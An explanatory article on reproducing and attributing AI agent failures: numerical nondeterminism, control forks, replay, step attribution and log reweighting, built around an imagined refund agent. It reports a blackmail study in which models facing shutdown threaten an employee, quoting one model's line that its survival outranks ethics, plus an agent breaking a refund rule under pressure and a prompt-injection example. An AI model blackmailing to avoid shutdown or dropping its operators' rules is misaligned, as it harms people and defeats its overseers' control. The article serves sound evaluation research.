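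| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The largest figure, 9.15, is the standard deviation of 12 scores, so the best and worst scores must be at least 17.5 points apart. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so that gap is at least six problems. Such a small test exaggerates the effect on scores, and the figures for MATH500 are much lower.

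The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Yuan and colleagues let them write up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the other two models, so they had many more opportunities to diverge. Their most likely next tokens were also often close in probability. On MATH500, the smaller DeepSeek model gave different answers on different set-ups for more than 90% of the problems in BF16, but for only 2.2% in FP32. An answer counted as different if any token changed, even if the final result was the same. Many agents use reasoning models, so testers will probably see results closer to these than to those for the other two models.

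Higher precision makes the rounding errors smaller, so fewer near-ties flip, but it does not remove the errors and takes about twice the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise that stores the model's weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It needed 34% less memory than using 32 bits for both, and answers diverged on fewer than 3.4% of problems. The choice between higher precision and batch-invariant kernels depends on whether the test has to move to another machine, because the kernels guarantee identical answers on one set-up, while higher precision makes differences rare across many.

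### Control forks at temperature 0

Questions and answers give only a rough idea of what happens in a long agent run. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured the variation directly with control forks, as part of a study of switching models mid-task. An agent worked on coding problems from SWE-bench at temperature 0. To make each fork, Gonuguntla went back to a point 30% or 70% of the way through a run, rebuilt the files by rerunning the recorded commands, and let the same model continue from the recorded messages.

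How often forks departed from the original run differed greatly between two serving set-ups. The first ran a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, compressed to the FP8 number format, and 96% of its early forks and 90% of its late ones diverged at some point. The second ran a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights and another kind of compression, AWQ, and only 53% of its early forks and 50% of its late ones did. Forks also diverged sooner on the first set-up, where the first action differed in 35% of early forks, compared with 6% on the second.

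The rebuilt files are an unlikely explanation, because 99.99% of the re-executed commands returned the same exit code as before. This check is incomplete, since an exit code usually shows only whether a command succeeded. Gonuguntla blames the FP8 serving, but the two set-ups also used models of different sizes, so the study can't separate the effect of the compression from the effect of the model.

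None of the 359 control forks changed whether the agent solved its task. This is only limited evidence that outcomes are stable, because the agents solved at most 3% of the tasks in the original runs, and a fork could behave differently and still fail. A small difference could more easily change the outcome in the lamp shop, where the agent fails three times in ten.

A tester therefore needs control forks even at temperature 0. If a fork without the threat ends differently from the original run, the cause may be the missing threat or a rounding error that flipped a near-tie. Running more forks at temperature 0 helps distinguish these causes, but it does not estimate how often the agent would fail at temperature 1, because rounding errors mainly affect close decisions and how often they do so depends on the server's load.

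Load can also bias the comparison, as it can with the driving simulators. This could happen if the tester runs all the forks with the threat during a busy afternoon and all the others at night. Alternating between the two kinds of fork makes this less likely.

### What users of hosted models cannot fix

All of these remedies require control over the serving software. Many of the strongest models run only on their providers' computers, where the tester can't choose the kernels, the GPUs or the other requests in the batch. The tester can change only the settings the provider offers, and these give less control than their names suggest.

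OpenAI has allowed users to send a seed, but its guide *Advanced usage* describes the results as only "(mostly) deterministic". Each response can include a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the configuration of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* warns of a small chance that responses differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, which covers the same two features, says some variation in such cases is "not uncommon". Google's models also accept a seed, but LangChain, which makes software for building agents, describes this as a best effort without a guarantee.

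OpenAI may be phasing out its seed setting. *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a question on OpenAI's user forum, points out that the newer Responses interface has no seed setting and that the older Chat Completions interface marks it as deprecated. A forum post is weak evidence of OpenAI's plans, but OpenAI's own guide also presents the seed as a feature of Chat Completions.

Some models no longer have a temperature setting. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature or two related settings, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the same of Claude Sonnet 5. OpenRouter ignores these settings if a user sends them, so a tester could ask for temperature 0, get no error message, and wrongly describe the results as free of random sampling.

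With such a model, the tester can't rely on exact replay, only on repeated runs having the same distribution of outcomes. The software described in *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports how often the model repeats its recorded actions instead of assuming that it will. Shah also found that a model running on a local computer, with a fixed seed and only one request at a time, replayed exactly. This is the simplest remedy for anyone who can download the model, though running 100 forks one after another takes a long time.

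#### Updates behind a model name

Even getting the same distribution of answers requires the model to stay the same, and a hosted model may change. A general name such as "gpt-5" can later refer to a newer version, so testers should use a name that includes a date, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The servers can still change under a dated name. OpenAI says that it may update their numerical configuration a few times a year, and that the fingerprint changes when it does.

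If a tester runs 100 lamp-shop forks with the threat in March and 100 without it in April, and the provider updates its servers in between, any difference in failure rates could come from the threat, the update or both. Alternating the two kinds of fork protects this comparison as well, because an update would affect about equal numbers of each. It does not protect a comparison with the original run, which may predate the update. The tester can at least save the fingerprint with every response and repeat the control forks whenever the fingerprint changes. If a provider offers no fingerprint, regular control forks may be the only way to detect an update.

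#### Retirement

Eventually, the provider withdraws the model. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on December 11, 2026, about 16 months after the date in GPT-5's full name, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it gave only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It may withdraw preview models with about two weeks' notice. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

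Other providers set their own dates. Claude Opus 4.7 will remain available on Amazon's cloud service until at least April 16, 2027, a year after its launch, according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*. A tester who expects to investigate a failure later should check these dates before choosing a model and run the control forks while it is still available.

The 71 failed AppWorld runs that Liu and Lu examined came from a 2024 version of GPT-4o. After OpenAI shuts that model down, researchers will still be able to re-execute the recorded code and rebuild the databases. But unless OpenAI makes an exception, they will not be able to restart a run partway through to see what the same model would do next. Another model could continue from that point, but researchers would learn little from its choices about why GPT-4o made the original mistake.

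## Finding the step that caused a failure

The forks with and without the threat tested a suspect that the tester already had in mind. Often the tester has only a recording of a failed run and no idea where in it to look. Suppose the run that ended in the PayPal refund had seven steps:

1. The agent looks up the customer.
2. It looks up the order.
3. It reads the refund rule.
4. It explains that it can refund only to the card or a gift card, and the customer threatens to complain.
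5. It apologises and promises to make an exception.
6. It calls the refund tool with the PayPal account.
7. It confirms the refund.

The agent had already promised the refund before step 6, and the tool call that moved the money only carried out that promise. A developer who wants to prevent the next forbidden refund should probably look at how the agent answers angry customers. Shah gives a similar example, in which a customer's message contains hidden instructions to ignore the rules. The agent decides on the refund after reading the message and calls the tool one step later. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the consequences of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later.

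### Judging from the transcript

The easiest way to find the step is to read the transcript, or to have a language model read it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models do this. They collected failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together, and three experts labelled the responsible agent and step in each of 184 cases. The best methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time.

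Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on the same dataset, Who&When. The models found the labelled step in 43% to 52% of short transcripts (nine steps on average) and 25% to 39% of long ones (29 steps on average). *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the best 2025 results as 25.5% on short transcripts and 8.8% on long ones. The new percentages for long transcripts are consistent with a test set of only 28, where each transcript is worth 3.6 points, so the ranking of the new models means little.

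Even a perfect score would show only that a model agrees with the experts who wrote the labels. Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, but the experts identified it from the logs, without correcting the mistake and rerunning the task. The labeling took them about 84 hours, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels.

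Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failed runs in the simulated airline and shop of *τ-bench*. For each run, they looked for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. They found one in only 66 runs (11%), and in about 2% of the shop runs. In most of the other runs, the agent gave up while the task was still possible, and by convention they labeled the point where it stopped as the decisive step.

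This convention makes the labels easy to guess. A rule that always picks the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. On the 66 failures with a decisive step that replay could confirm, the same rule did about as well as chance. A forbidden refund belongs to this second group, so the lamp shop's tester would learn very little from a method's score on failures labeled by the convention.

Researchers can also create failures with a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its developers made each one by inserting a single error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. The labels for which step caused the failure therefore don't depend on anyone's reading of a transcript, but inserting an error can leave traces in the run.

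Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found such a trace in 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. In all but one, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error. A simple classifier that read each step alone picked the step with the error every time. Language models trained on the labels scored 99.7% to 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers filled in the missing reasoning after the error. Models without such training scored only 56% to 59% before the change and lost at most nine points.

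These results also make a finding by Zheng and colleagues harder to interpret. They trained a small classifier on the internal activations of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The classifier located 48% of the errors in short transcripts, while the model's own answers located at most 14%. They conclude that models contain more information about the cause than their answers show. That may be true, but only the classifier learned from labelled examples, so part of the gap could come from cues in the labels.

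### Redrawing one step at a time

A tester who can restore the shop can find the step by experiment instead of relying on the transcript, as Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* does. The tester keeps every step before step *k* as recorded, lets the agent choose step *k* again, and runs the test to the end. Since the agent's choices involve chance, the tester repeats this many times and counts how often the failure still occurs. The tester can then compare the count for each step with the recorded run, which failed.

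The following results for the lamp-shop run are invented. They assume that the customer always makes the threat after a refusal, and that the tester makes 100 new runs for each step.

| Step that the agent chooses again | Forbidden refunds in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| 1. Look up the customer | 30 |
| 2. Look up the order | 31 |
| 3. Read the refund rule | 29 |
| 4. Explain the rule | 30 |
| 5. Answer the threat | 30 |
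| 6. Call the refund tool | 98 |
| 7. Confirm the refund | 100 |

Redrawing step 1, where the agent looks up the customer, prevents 70 of 100 failures even though that step has nothing to do with the refund rule, because the agent also makes all its later choices again, including its answer to the threat. Redrawing any of the first five steps gives it a new chance to refuse, so the step that mattered can't be identified from the size of the effect.

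Shah looks for the latest step whose redraw still rescues the run, and calls it the point of commitment. A step qualifies if the confidence interval for its effect excludes zero. Here the point of commitment is step 5. If the tester keeps the promise and redraws only the tool call, the agent nearly always goes through with the refund.

That makes the answer depend on the number of runs. Redrawing step 6 rescued two runs in 100, too few for the bootstrap intervals Shah uses to rule out an effect of zero. (A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the results.) With 1,000 runs and about 20 rescues, the interval would exclude zero, and the point of commitment would move to step 6 even though the agent had not changed. The tester can avoid this by deciding beforehand how large an effect has to be to count.

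The rule also works poorly if the agent slides into a failure gradually. Suppose the seven counts were 30, 30, 45, 60, 80, 98 and 100. The latest step with a sizeable effect is still step 5, but much had gone wrong before it. Comparing neighbouring rows shows how much each step added. Redrawing step 5 keeps step 4 as recorded, while redrawing step 4 does not, so step 4 and the customer's reply to it account for the rise from 60 to 80. Step 5 added 18 points, and steps 2 and 3 added 15 each. In the original table, step 5 added 68 points and no other step added more than two.

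Redrawing a step shows where the agent committed itself but not why. To investigate why, the tester can also use Shah's software to force a particular action, replace a tool's response, edit the conversation so far, or let a different model take over. For example, once the table points to step 5, the tester can return to just before that step and remove the threat.

The evidence that the method works is still limited. It found the right step in Shah's tests on small artificial models with a known cause, but Shah did not test it on real agents whose failures had a known cause. The demonstrations also use imitation tools, because redrawing a step is dangerous if every new run can send a real payment. If a language model judges whether each run failed, its mistakes add noise, so Shah recommends fixed rules for anything important. In the lamp shop, checking the refunds table is enough.

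### Failures that need two mistakes

Some failures happen only if two things go wrong. Suppose the agent writes down the wrong payment method early on, and later issues the refund without checking its note against the order. Doing either step correctly would have prevented the forbidden refund. Suppose also that each time the tester redraws one of these steps, the agent repeats that step's mistake with probability 0.3, regardless of what happened at the other step.

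The probability of failure then depends on which of the recorded mistakes the tester keeps:

| Mistakes kept as recorded | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Only the first | 0.3 |
| Only the second | 0.3 |
| Both | 1 |

Together, the two recorded mistakes raised the probability of failure by 0.91, from 0.09 to 1. When the tester redraws the first step, the agent also makes the second choice again, and the failure rate falls by 0.91. When the tester redraws only the second step, it falls by 0.7. These two effects add up to 1.61, far more than the total increase, so they can't be treated as each step's share of it. Blaming only the point of commitment, which is the second step, would assign no blame to the first.

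The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors, gives a fairer split. It adds the contributors one at a time, notes how much each one changes the result, and averages over every possible order. With two mistakes there are two orders. If the first mistake comes first, it raises the probability of failure from 0.09 to 0.3, which is 0.21. If it comes second, it raises the probability from 0.3 to 1, which is 0.7. Its share is the average:

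½ × (0.21 + 0.70) = 0.455

The second mistake has the same share by symmetry, and the two add up to 0.91. Shah ran this case with a third, irrelevant step added. The software's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes and about zero for the third step, and they totaled 0.909.

The calculation requires much more computation for longer runs. Seven steps can be kept or redrawn in 128 combinations, and 30 steps in more than a billion. Shah's software therefore samples a limited number of orders and reports how uncertain the shares are.

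A second difficulty is that some combinations keep a later step after redrawing an earlier one. If the agent now refuses the refund at step 5, keeping step 6 means forcing it to issue the refund anyway. The agent would hardly ever produce such a run, yet the shares depend partly on the run's failure rate.

### Redrawing single sentences of reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a tester can also search within a step for the cause of a failure. Before promising the exception, the lamp-shop agent might write, "A complaint would look bad, so I should keep this customer happy." The agent might have made the promise without writing this, even though it sounds like an explanation.

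Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed a test for finding which sentences in a model's reasoning affect its final answer. For each of ten difficult mathematics problems, they took one correct and one incorrect solution by a DeepSeek model. For each sentence in these solutions, they ran the model 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it, and compared the final answers. If the two sets of answers differ a lot, the sentence affected the outcome.

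A replacement sentence often means the same as the original, which would make an important sentence look unimportant. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the runs in which the replacement differed in meaning, according to a numerical measure of similarity. The test takes a lot of computation because the average solution had 144 sentences and needed more than 14,000 runs from different starting points.

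An older approach interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. This tends to rate sentences that carry out calculations as the most influential. But the model's choice of plan may have already made a calculation inevitable, in which case its influence should be attributed to the plan. When Bogdan and colleagues let the model continue normally, the most influential sentences were those that set a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work.

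*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to misbehaviour. In its test scenario, an agent that faces shutdown can blackmail an employee by threatening to reveal his affair. Four reasoning models sometimes did this, and some wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". A reader of the transcript would naturally assume that the motive was a wish to survive.

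The researchers took 20 blackmailing runs from each model and redrew each sentence 100 times. After a single redraw, the model may express the removed idea again a few sentences later, so they kept redrawing until the idea no longer reappeared and counted the attempts. Statements about self-preservation took about one to four attempts to remove, fewer than any other kind of sentence.

Removing these statements also made almost no difference to the outcome. Macar and colleagues measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. For self-preservation, it was about 0.001 to 0.003, roughly the difference between a 50% and a 52% to 54% chance of a yes-or-no outcome. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

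Macar and colleagues conclude that self-preservation probably does not drive the blackmail in these scenarios. The experiment shows only that the sentences mentioning survival don't drive it. The model still reads about the shutdown in its instructions, which could influence it even if it writes no such sentence.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that information in a prompt can influence a model's reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and picked out 40 solutions that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint, kept the first part of the reasoning, and let the model finish. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint had affected many small choices in the reasoning, not just one sentence.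 To test whether the prospect of shutdown matters, a tester would have to change the scenario itself.

The paper also compares ways of changing a sentence. To discourage blackmail, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts, which they wrote by hand or took from other models or from another run of the same model. These sentences changed the blackmail rate little. When the model itself had generated a sentence with the intended meaning at that point, the effect was much larger, and in some cases the blackmail was eliminated.

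One likely reason is that a foreign sentence fits badly and the model ignores or corrects it. In the blackmail scenario, 24% to 28% of foreign sentences had no visible effect on the text around them, compared with 11% of the model's own. In the lamp shop, a tester might write "I must follow the refund rule" into the agent's reasoning and see the agent issue the refund anyway. The agent might have ignored the sentence because it fit badly, so the tester could not conclude that thinking about the rule makes no difference.

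### Repairing a failure or drawing a luckier run

A tester who finds a suspicious step will want to fix it and see whether the failure goes away. The lamp-shop agent follows the rule in seven runs out of ten, so a failed test rerun from the beginning succeeds 70% of the time even if the tester changes nothing. In three attempts, at least one succeeds 97% of the time. A tester who adds a line to the instructions and tries again up to three times will therefore almost always seem to have fixed the failure, even if the line has no effect.

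In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) investigated how much this matters in practice. They ran 200 web tasks on three systems of cooperating agents, which gave 536 usable failures. All three systems used the same DeepSeek model at temperature 0. Their replay program, SymTrace, records every answer from the language model and the tools. In a replay, it restarts the system and supplies the recorded answers up to a chosen step, as long as the system makes the same requests as before. After that step, everything runs live.

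The researchers first tried to reproduce each failure, three times with a full rerun and three times with a replay up to the step where human annotators had located the problem. A language model judged whether the new run failed in the same way. The failure recurred in 67.97% of full reruns and 80.78% of replays. It recurred in all three attempts for 41% of cases with full reruns and 52% with replays.

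The replays fell short of 100% partly because the faulty step ran live. In 71% of cases, only two or three recorded steps came before it, so the replay had little to hold fixed. The advantage over a full rerun was 10 percentage points in those cases and 26 points where at least nine steps came before the fault. Live websites also changed, and in one replay Wikipedia returned an error message instead of the original page. The judge also made mistakes, rejecting five genuine reproductions in a check of 72 of its verdicts.

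Luan and colleagues then compared six ways of repairing the failures. Three restarted the whole task and allowed up to three attempts. The other three went back to one step and allowed a single attempt.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again without advice | up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Start again after the system reviews its own answer | up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Start again with advice from a critic | up to 3 | 3.73% |
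| Go back to the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Go back to a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Go back to a suspicious step with specific advice | 1 | 20.15% |

Starting again without advice worked slightly better than starting again with advice from reviews and critics. In the last method, SymTrace uses fixed rules and a language model to check each step for signs of trouble, such as repeating an action without progress. When it finds one, it goes back, adds an instruction that addresses the problem, and lets the agents continue.

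This method repaired a fifth of failures in a single attempt, nearly three times the rate of the best of the others. It is less clear how much of the gain came from choosing the right step and how much from the advice, because the experiment changed both together. None of the other methods went back to the suspicious step without giving advice. Such a comparison, equivalent to Canale and Soulis's placebo, would have shown how many of the 108 repaired runs needed only another attempt.

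Luan and colleagues also reran 54 tasks that had originally succeeded, three times each. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. One success is therefore weak evidence that a system has stopped making a mistake. Another task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The original run failed because the web pages the system read did not contain the data. In a full rerun, the system also lacked the data but guessed 30% from general weather patterns, which happened to be the accepted answer.

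This instability is also a reason for caution about failures that researchers create by inserting an error. If a system often fails from that point even without the error, then the error did not cause some of the failures that followed it. Researchers could see how common this is by continuing each run several times without the error.

In the lamp shop, control forks from just before step 5 would show how often runs succeed without the repair. If 5 of 100 runs fail with an added reminder of the refund rule and 30 of 100 control forks fail without it, the reminder prevents about 25 failures per 100 runs. The other 70 successful runs would have gone well anyway.

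### Editing the history while the world stays the same

An agent may also fail because of something it read or wrote much earlier. To check this, the tester can restore the environment at a later point, change only the conversation the agent sees, and let the agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four kinds of edit: correcting an earlier mistake, attributing the same words to a different source, replacing part of the history with neutral text of the same length, and inserting a mistake that did not occur.

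Such edits can have large effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues that presented identical wrong claims either as the model's own thoughts or as messages from a user, a tool or a memory. Models openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims were presented as messages. In another experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, agents played a repeated game in which they could cooperate or not. Replacing the records of 78 of the 80 earlier rounds with invented records of cooperation raised one model's cooperation rate from 6.9% to 97.4%.

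What such an edit measures is the effect of what the agent is reading now, with the world as it is. It leaves out anything that the earlier mistake did to the world. Suppose the lamp-shop agent wrongly notes that the customer paid with PayPal and also saves this to the order. These invented figures show the difference:

| What the tester corrects | Forbidden refunds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| The note in the conversation | 40% |
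| The note and the order record | 10% |

Correcting the note alone lowers the failure rate by 20 points, while correcting both the note and the order record lowers it by 50. A tester who corrected only the note would conclude that the early mistake played a minor part. The 20-point figure measures how much it helps to correct the agent's conversation at this stage without changing the database. It may also vary with the database. If the order record were already correct, fixing the note might lower the failure rate by only about five points. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the tester has to correct both or fork before it happened, as with the deleted refund call discussed earlier.

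### A proposed reporting standard and its costs

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that researchers too often explain agent failures by labelling finished transcripts and counting the labels. They give an example from their own work with ActBench, a collection of 24,000 runs, some ordinary and some with attacks meant to make the agent do something unsafe. Of the successful attacks they could classify, 84.9% reached the agent through a response from an online service. This doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the classified tasks used that route. After adjusting for the type of attack and the type of harm, they could not tell whether the route made any difference.

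They propose that anyone who claims an agent failed because of something in its history should test the claim by intervention. The researcher restores the state partway through the run, changes only the part of the history blamed for the failure, and lets the same agent continue. The report should include a measured check of the restoration against a run with an unedited history, and evidence that the check can detect differences. If exact replay is unavailable, the researcher has to repeat the runs and compare rates.

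Few studies of agent failures restore a working state midway through a run and continue the same agent from there. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. The first model found one paper that did this, and the second found three. These counts are rough because the models read short summaries instead of the papers. The researchers also looked more closely at methods that continue runs after a change, including *Causal Agent Replay*, and found none that reported a measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs.

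Following the standard would take a lot of work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sketch an experiment, which they have not run, to find out why agents do worse late in long tasks. It would compare eight versions of the history at each of 288 restored states, with three runs per version, for a total of 6,912 continuations. Before using a state, the tester would restore five copies of it and compare an unedited continuation with a separate reference run. The language model that prepares the edited histories would first have to pass a test on 400 artificial errors and 200 human-labelled passages.

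Even an experiment of this size could reliably detect only differences of at least eight to ten percentage points. The researchers estimate that showing two versions of the history have the same effect to within five points would require the equivalent of about 1,500 independent pairs of runs, and the design provides 400 to 550. The design also includes two smaller test environments, with 36 to 48 states, and a separate comparison on two hosted models. These could detect only differences of roughly 20 points or more.

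Hosted models add a further obstacle because they can answer the same request differently. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's reruns with a hosted model, 52 of the 56 requests differed from the recorded ones. The other four had the same text and seed, but none of their answers matched the originals. On a server that the researchers controlled, all 34 answers matched.

The proposal allows researchers to use a quicker method, such as a language model that reads transcripts, if they first validate it on a representative set of failures whose causes they have confirmed by intervention, and report how often it is wrong. Someone would have to build that set, but others could then use it. The set would have to include natural failures as well as inserted ones, because a method can do well on one kind and badly on the other. In Xu and Gao's audit, a classifier that read only the words of the current step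 found 66% of inserted errors but 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of inserted errors and 55% of natural ones.

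## Replaying recordings and reconstructing real incidents

To find a faulty step by experiment, a tester needs an environment that responds to whatever the agent does next. Sometimes the tester has only a recording of how the environment responded to the original agent's actions. This recording can mislead the tester as soon as the new run differs from the original.

### Recorded traffic that cannot react

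Developers of driverless cars can test new software on recordings of real traffic. The software controls the tested car, while all the other cars move exactly as they did in the recording.

Suppose a recording includes a car 20 metres behind the tested car, and both are travelling at 15 metres per second. The original driver kept going, but the new software detects a ball rolling towards the road and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The recorded car doesn't slow down. After *t* seconds the gap has shrunk by *t*² metres, so the cars collide after about 4.5 seconds.

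A real driver behind the tested car would probably have braked too. If that driver brakes just as hard but starts one second later, the car behind travels 15 metres further than the tested car before stopping, and the two end up 5 metres apart. The collision in the replay therefore counts against the new software, even though an attentive driver would have avoided it.

A replay can also make software look safer than it is. Suppose that in another recording, a driver slowed down to let the tested car into the lane. The new software hesitates and signals too late, but the recorded car slows down anyway, leaving a gap that a real driver might not have left.

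Reactive simulation replaces the recorded cars with simulated ones that respond to the tested car. This removes both errors but adds an assumption about how people drive. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react instead of one, the car needs an extra 22.5 metres, and the cars collide after all. The tester should therefore try a range of realistic reaction times and report how the result changes.

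Recordings are still useful for questions that don't depend on the tested car's actions, such as whether the software recognises the ball in the camera image. They also work while the car stays close to its recorded path.

Engineers call a system a closed loop if its actions affect what it observes next, and an open loop if they don't. A car in traffic and an agent in the lamp shop are both closed loops, but a replay treats them as open loops.

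### Switching models in the middle of a task

The same mistake can occur in tests of model routers, programs that send each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. Testers usually record every model's answer to every question once, then look up the answer from the model the router picks. This works for single questions because the question stays the same whichever model answers it. But some routers also switch models partway through an agent's task, and the new model's choices change what happens next.

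The control forks described earlier come from Gonuguntla's study of the effects of switching models partway through a run. In each of six rounds, one of the two Qwen3 models attempted 30 coding problems by typing commands, with a limit of 50 steps. At the 30% and 70% points of each run, Gonuguntla paired a control fork with one that switched to the other model, for about 900 runs in total.

Gonuguntla compared a fork with the rest of the original run by counting how many commands one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one list of commands into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer list. The table gives this as the share of commands changed, along with the share of the original run's remaining steps that came before the first difference. A replay would still have the agent in the right state only at those steps.

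| Switch | Fork at | Commands changed, control | Commands changed, switch | Steps still valid, control | Steps still valid, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large model | 30% | 67% | 94% | 27% | 3% |
| Small to large model | 70% | 49% | 75% | 63% | 34% |
| Large to small model | 30% | 23% | 90% | 74% | 8% |
| Large to small model | 70% | 16% | 61% | 86% | 39% |

After an early switch, the first command differed in 74% to 77% of forks. If the original run had 20 steps left, a replay would put the agent in the right state for only one or two of them on average. Late switches changed less, perhaps because more of the work was already finished when the second model took over. On the small model's server, a recording poorly predicted even what the same model would do next.

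The measure treats commands as equal only if they match letter for letter, so listing the files in a folder with one extra option counts as a departure even if it has no effect on the rest of the run. The control forks correct for this only partly, since two models may tend to write the same command differently.

#### Predicting the result from old logs

Differences in commands might not matter if the logs still predicted which tasks the agent solves. Gonuguntla had complete runs of both models on nearly every problem, so she could test this without new runs. To predict the result of a switch, she looked up whether the second model had solved the same problem when it worked alone from the start.

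The lamp shop example suggests why this could fail. Suppose a second model takes over just after the customer threatens to complain. In its own recorded run, the second model explained the refund rule so politely that the customer never made a threat. That run is no evidence of how it handles a customer who is already angry when it takes over.

The predictions from the logs were right for 351 of 356 switches, but predicting failure every time would have been right for 353, because nearly every run failed. The method predicted failure for all three switches that led to a solved task, and it predicted success for two that failed.

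Predictions from the logs were no better for the agent's repairs to the code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between predicted and actual repairs was at most 0.11. Even when a model's own earlier run was used to predict a control fork, the similarity was only 0.31 for the small model and 0.53 for the large one.

Five cases are too few to estimate how often log-based predictions fail. Both models were small, and they differed in compression as well as size. More capable models might follow more similar paths, or they might more often differ in ways that matter. The study shows that the recorded states stop applying soon after a switch, but Gonuguntla did not test whether log-based benchmarks rank routers in the wrong order.

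### Reweighting a log

Importance sampling is a statistical method that uses one agent's log to estimate how another agent would do. It gives more weight to recorded runs that the new agent would have been more likely to produce than the original agent, and less weight to the others.

The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and of the environment's responses. The environment responds to a given action with the same probabilities whichever agent takes it, so those terms cancel when one compares two agents. If *p* is the old agent's probability of the action it took at a step and *q* is the new agent's probability of the same action, the weight of a run with *n* steps is:

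*w* = (*q*₁/*p*₁) × (*q*₂/*p*₂) × … × (*q*ₙ/*p*ₙ)

This works well for a single decision. Suppose the old lamp-shop agent chooses the forbidden refund with probability 0.3 and the new one with probability 0.1. In 1,000 recorded runs, the old agent issues 300 forbidden refunds, and each of those runs gets a weight of 0.1/0.3, or one third. The other 700 runs each get a weight of 0.9/0.7. The weights add up to 100 for the refund runs and 900 for the others, so the estimated refund rate for the new agent is 100/1,000, or 10%, which matches its true probability.

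In longer runs, the weights become very unequal. The effective sample size is the number of recorded runs divided by the average squared weight, and it is roughly the number of ordinary runs that would give the same precision. For the single decision, the average squared weight is 0.3 × (1/3)² + 0.7 × (9/7)² ≈ 1.19, so 10,000 recorded runs give an effective sample size of about 8,400. If a run contains 50 independent decisions like this one, the average squared weight is 1.19⁵⁰, or roughly 6,000. The effective sample size is then less than two, because almost all the weight falls on a handful of runs in which the old agent happened to choose like the new one.

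The log stays useful for longer when the agents differ less. Gonuguntla argues that it is unlikely to stay useful for long after a switch between models, because the runs have up to 50 steps and most early switches change the first command.

Reweighting also can't supply actions that the log lacks. A language model can write almost any text, so the old agent may have had practically no chance of producing what the new one would write. For example, if the new agent would offer the customer a partial refund and a gift card, and no recorded agent ever did, the log contains no customer's reaction to that offer. Like coupling, reweighting needs both models' probabilities.

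Some refinements combine the weights with a second model trained to predict how a run will end. They reduce the noise, but the predictions may be wrong for actions that are rare in the log. Gonuguntla suggests trying such methods on agents and checking them against real forks.

### Asking a new model to continue old conversations

A developer about to replace the lamp-shop agent could test the new model on recorded conversations with real customers. The developer cuts each conversation off just before one of the old agent's replies and has the new model write that reply instead.

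The first new reply is a fair test of how the model responds to those messages, because the customer really wrote them. If the reply is a tool call, the developer can inspect it without carrying it out. But the customer's next recorded message was a reply to the old agent. If the old agent refused the refund and the new one offers an alternative, the recorded answer, "That's unacceptable", may no longer make sense.

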